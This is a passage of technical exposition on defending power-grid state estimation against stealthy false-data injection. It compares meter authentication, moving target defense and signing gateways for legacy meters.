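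Authentication can also stop stealthy injections, and it need not cover every meter. Suppose the operator protects a group of meters so that nobody can alter their readings, and let H_P be the rows of H for that group. A stealthy injection a = Hc must leave those readings unchanged, so

H_P c = 0

If the protected readings determine every angle, the only solution is c = 0, which is no attack. This takes n well-chosen meters for n unknown angles. On the triangle, protecting two of the three meters is enough, because the attacker can then alter only one reading, and doing so breaks the loop condition. On the 300-bus test system, it takes 299 of 1,122 meters, or 27%. Complete MTD, by comparison, is impossible on nearly all the test grids that Zhang and colleagues checked.

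The result assumes the linear model, allows errors small enough to hide in meter noise, and requires the protected group to determine every angle even after a line goes out of service. Authentication proves only where a message came from. Zografopoulos and colleagues point out that a controller may authenticate correctly and still act on stale or manipulated data, for example when someone has tampered with the meter. For such cases they favour designs that keep working when part of the system is compromised, such as controls that can isolate the affected section.

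Defenders of MTD reply that utilities cannot replace all their old equipment. Field devices stay in service for a long time, and Zografopoulos and colleagues note that the adoption of secure communication standards lags behind the installation of new devices. Lakshminarayana and colleagues argue that MTD avoids major upgrades, such as controllers capable of encryption, by reconfiguring what the grid already has. This is a good argument for a pool of models, which needs only computing time but protects only the learned detector. It is weaker for physical MTD, because most utilities would first have to buy devices for their lines, and Lakshminarayana and colleagues count new D-FACTS devices as an investment cost.

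Utilities can also secure an old meter without replacing it by placing a gateway beside it that signs each reading before it leaves the substation. An intruder on the wider network can then no longer alter the reading unnoticed. An attacker inside the substation could still alter it on the cable between the meter and the gateway, but would have to do the same at enough substations to make the false readings consistent with the grid.
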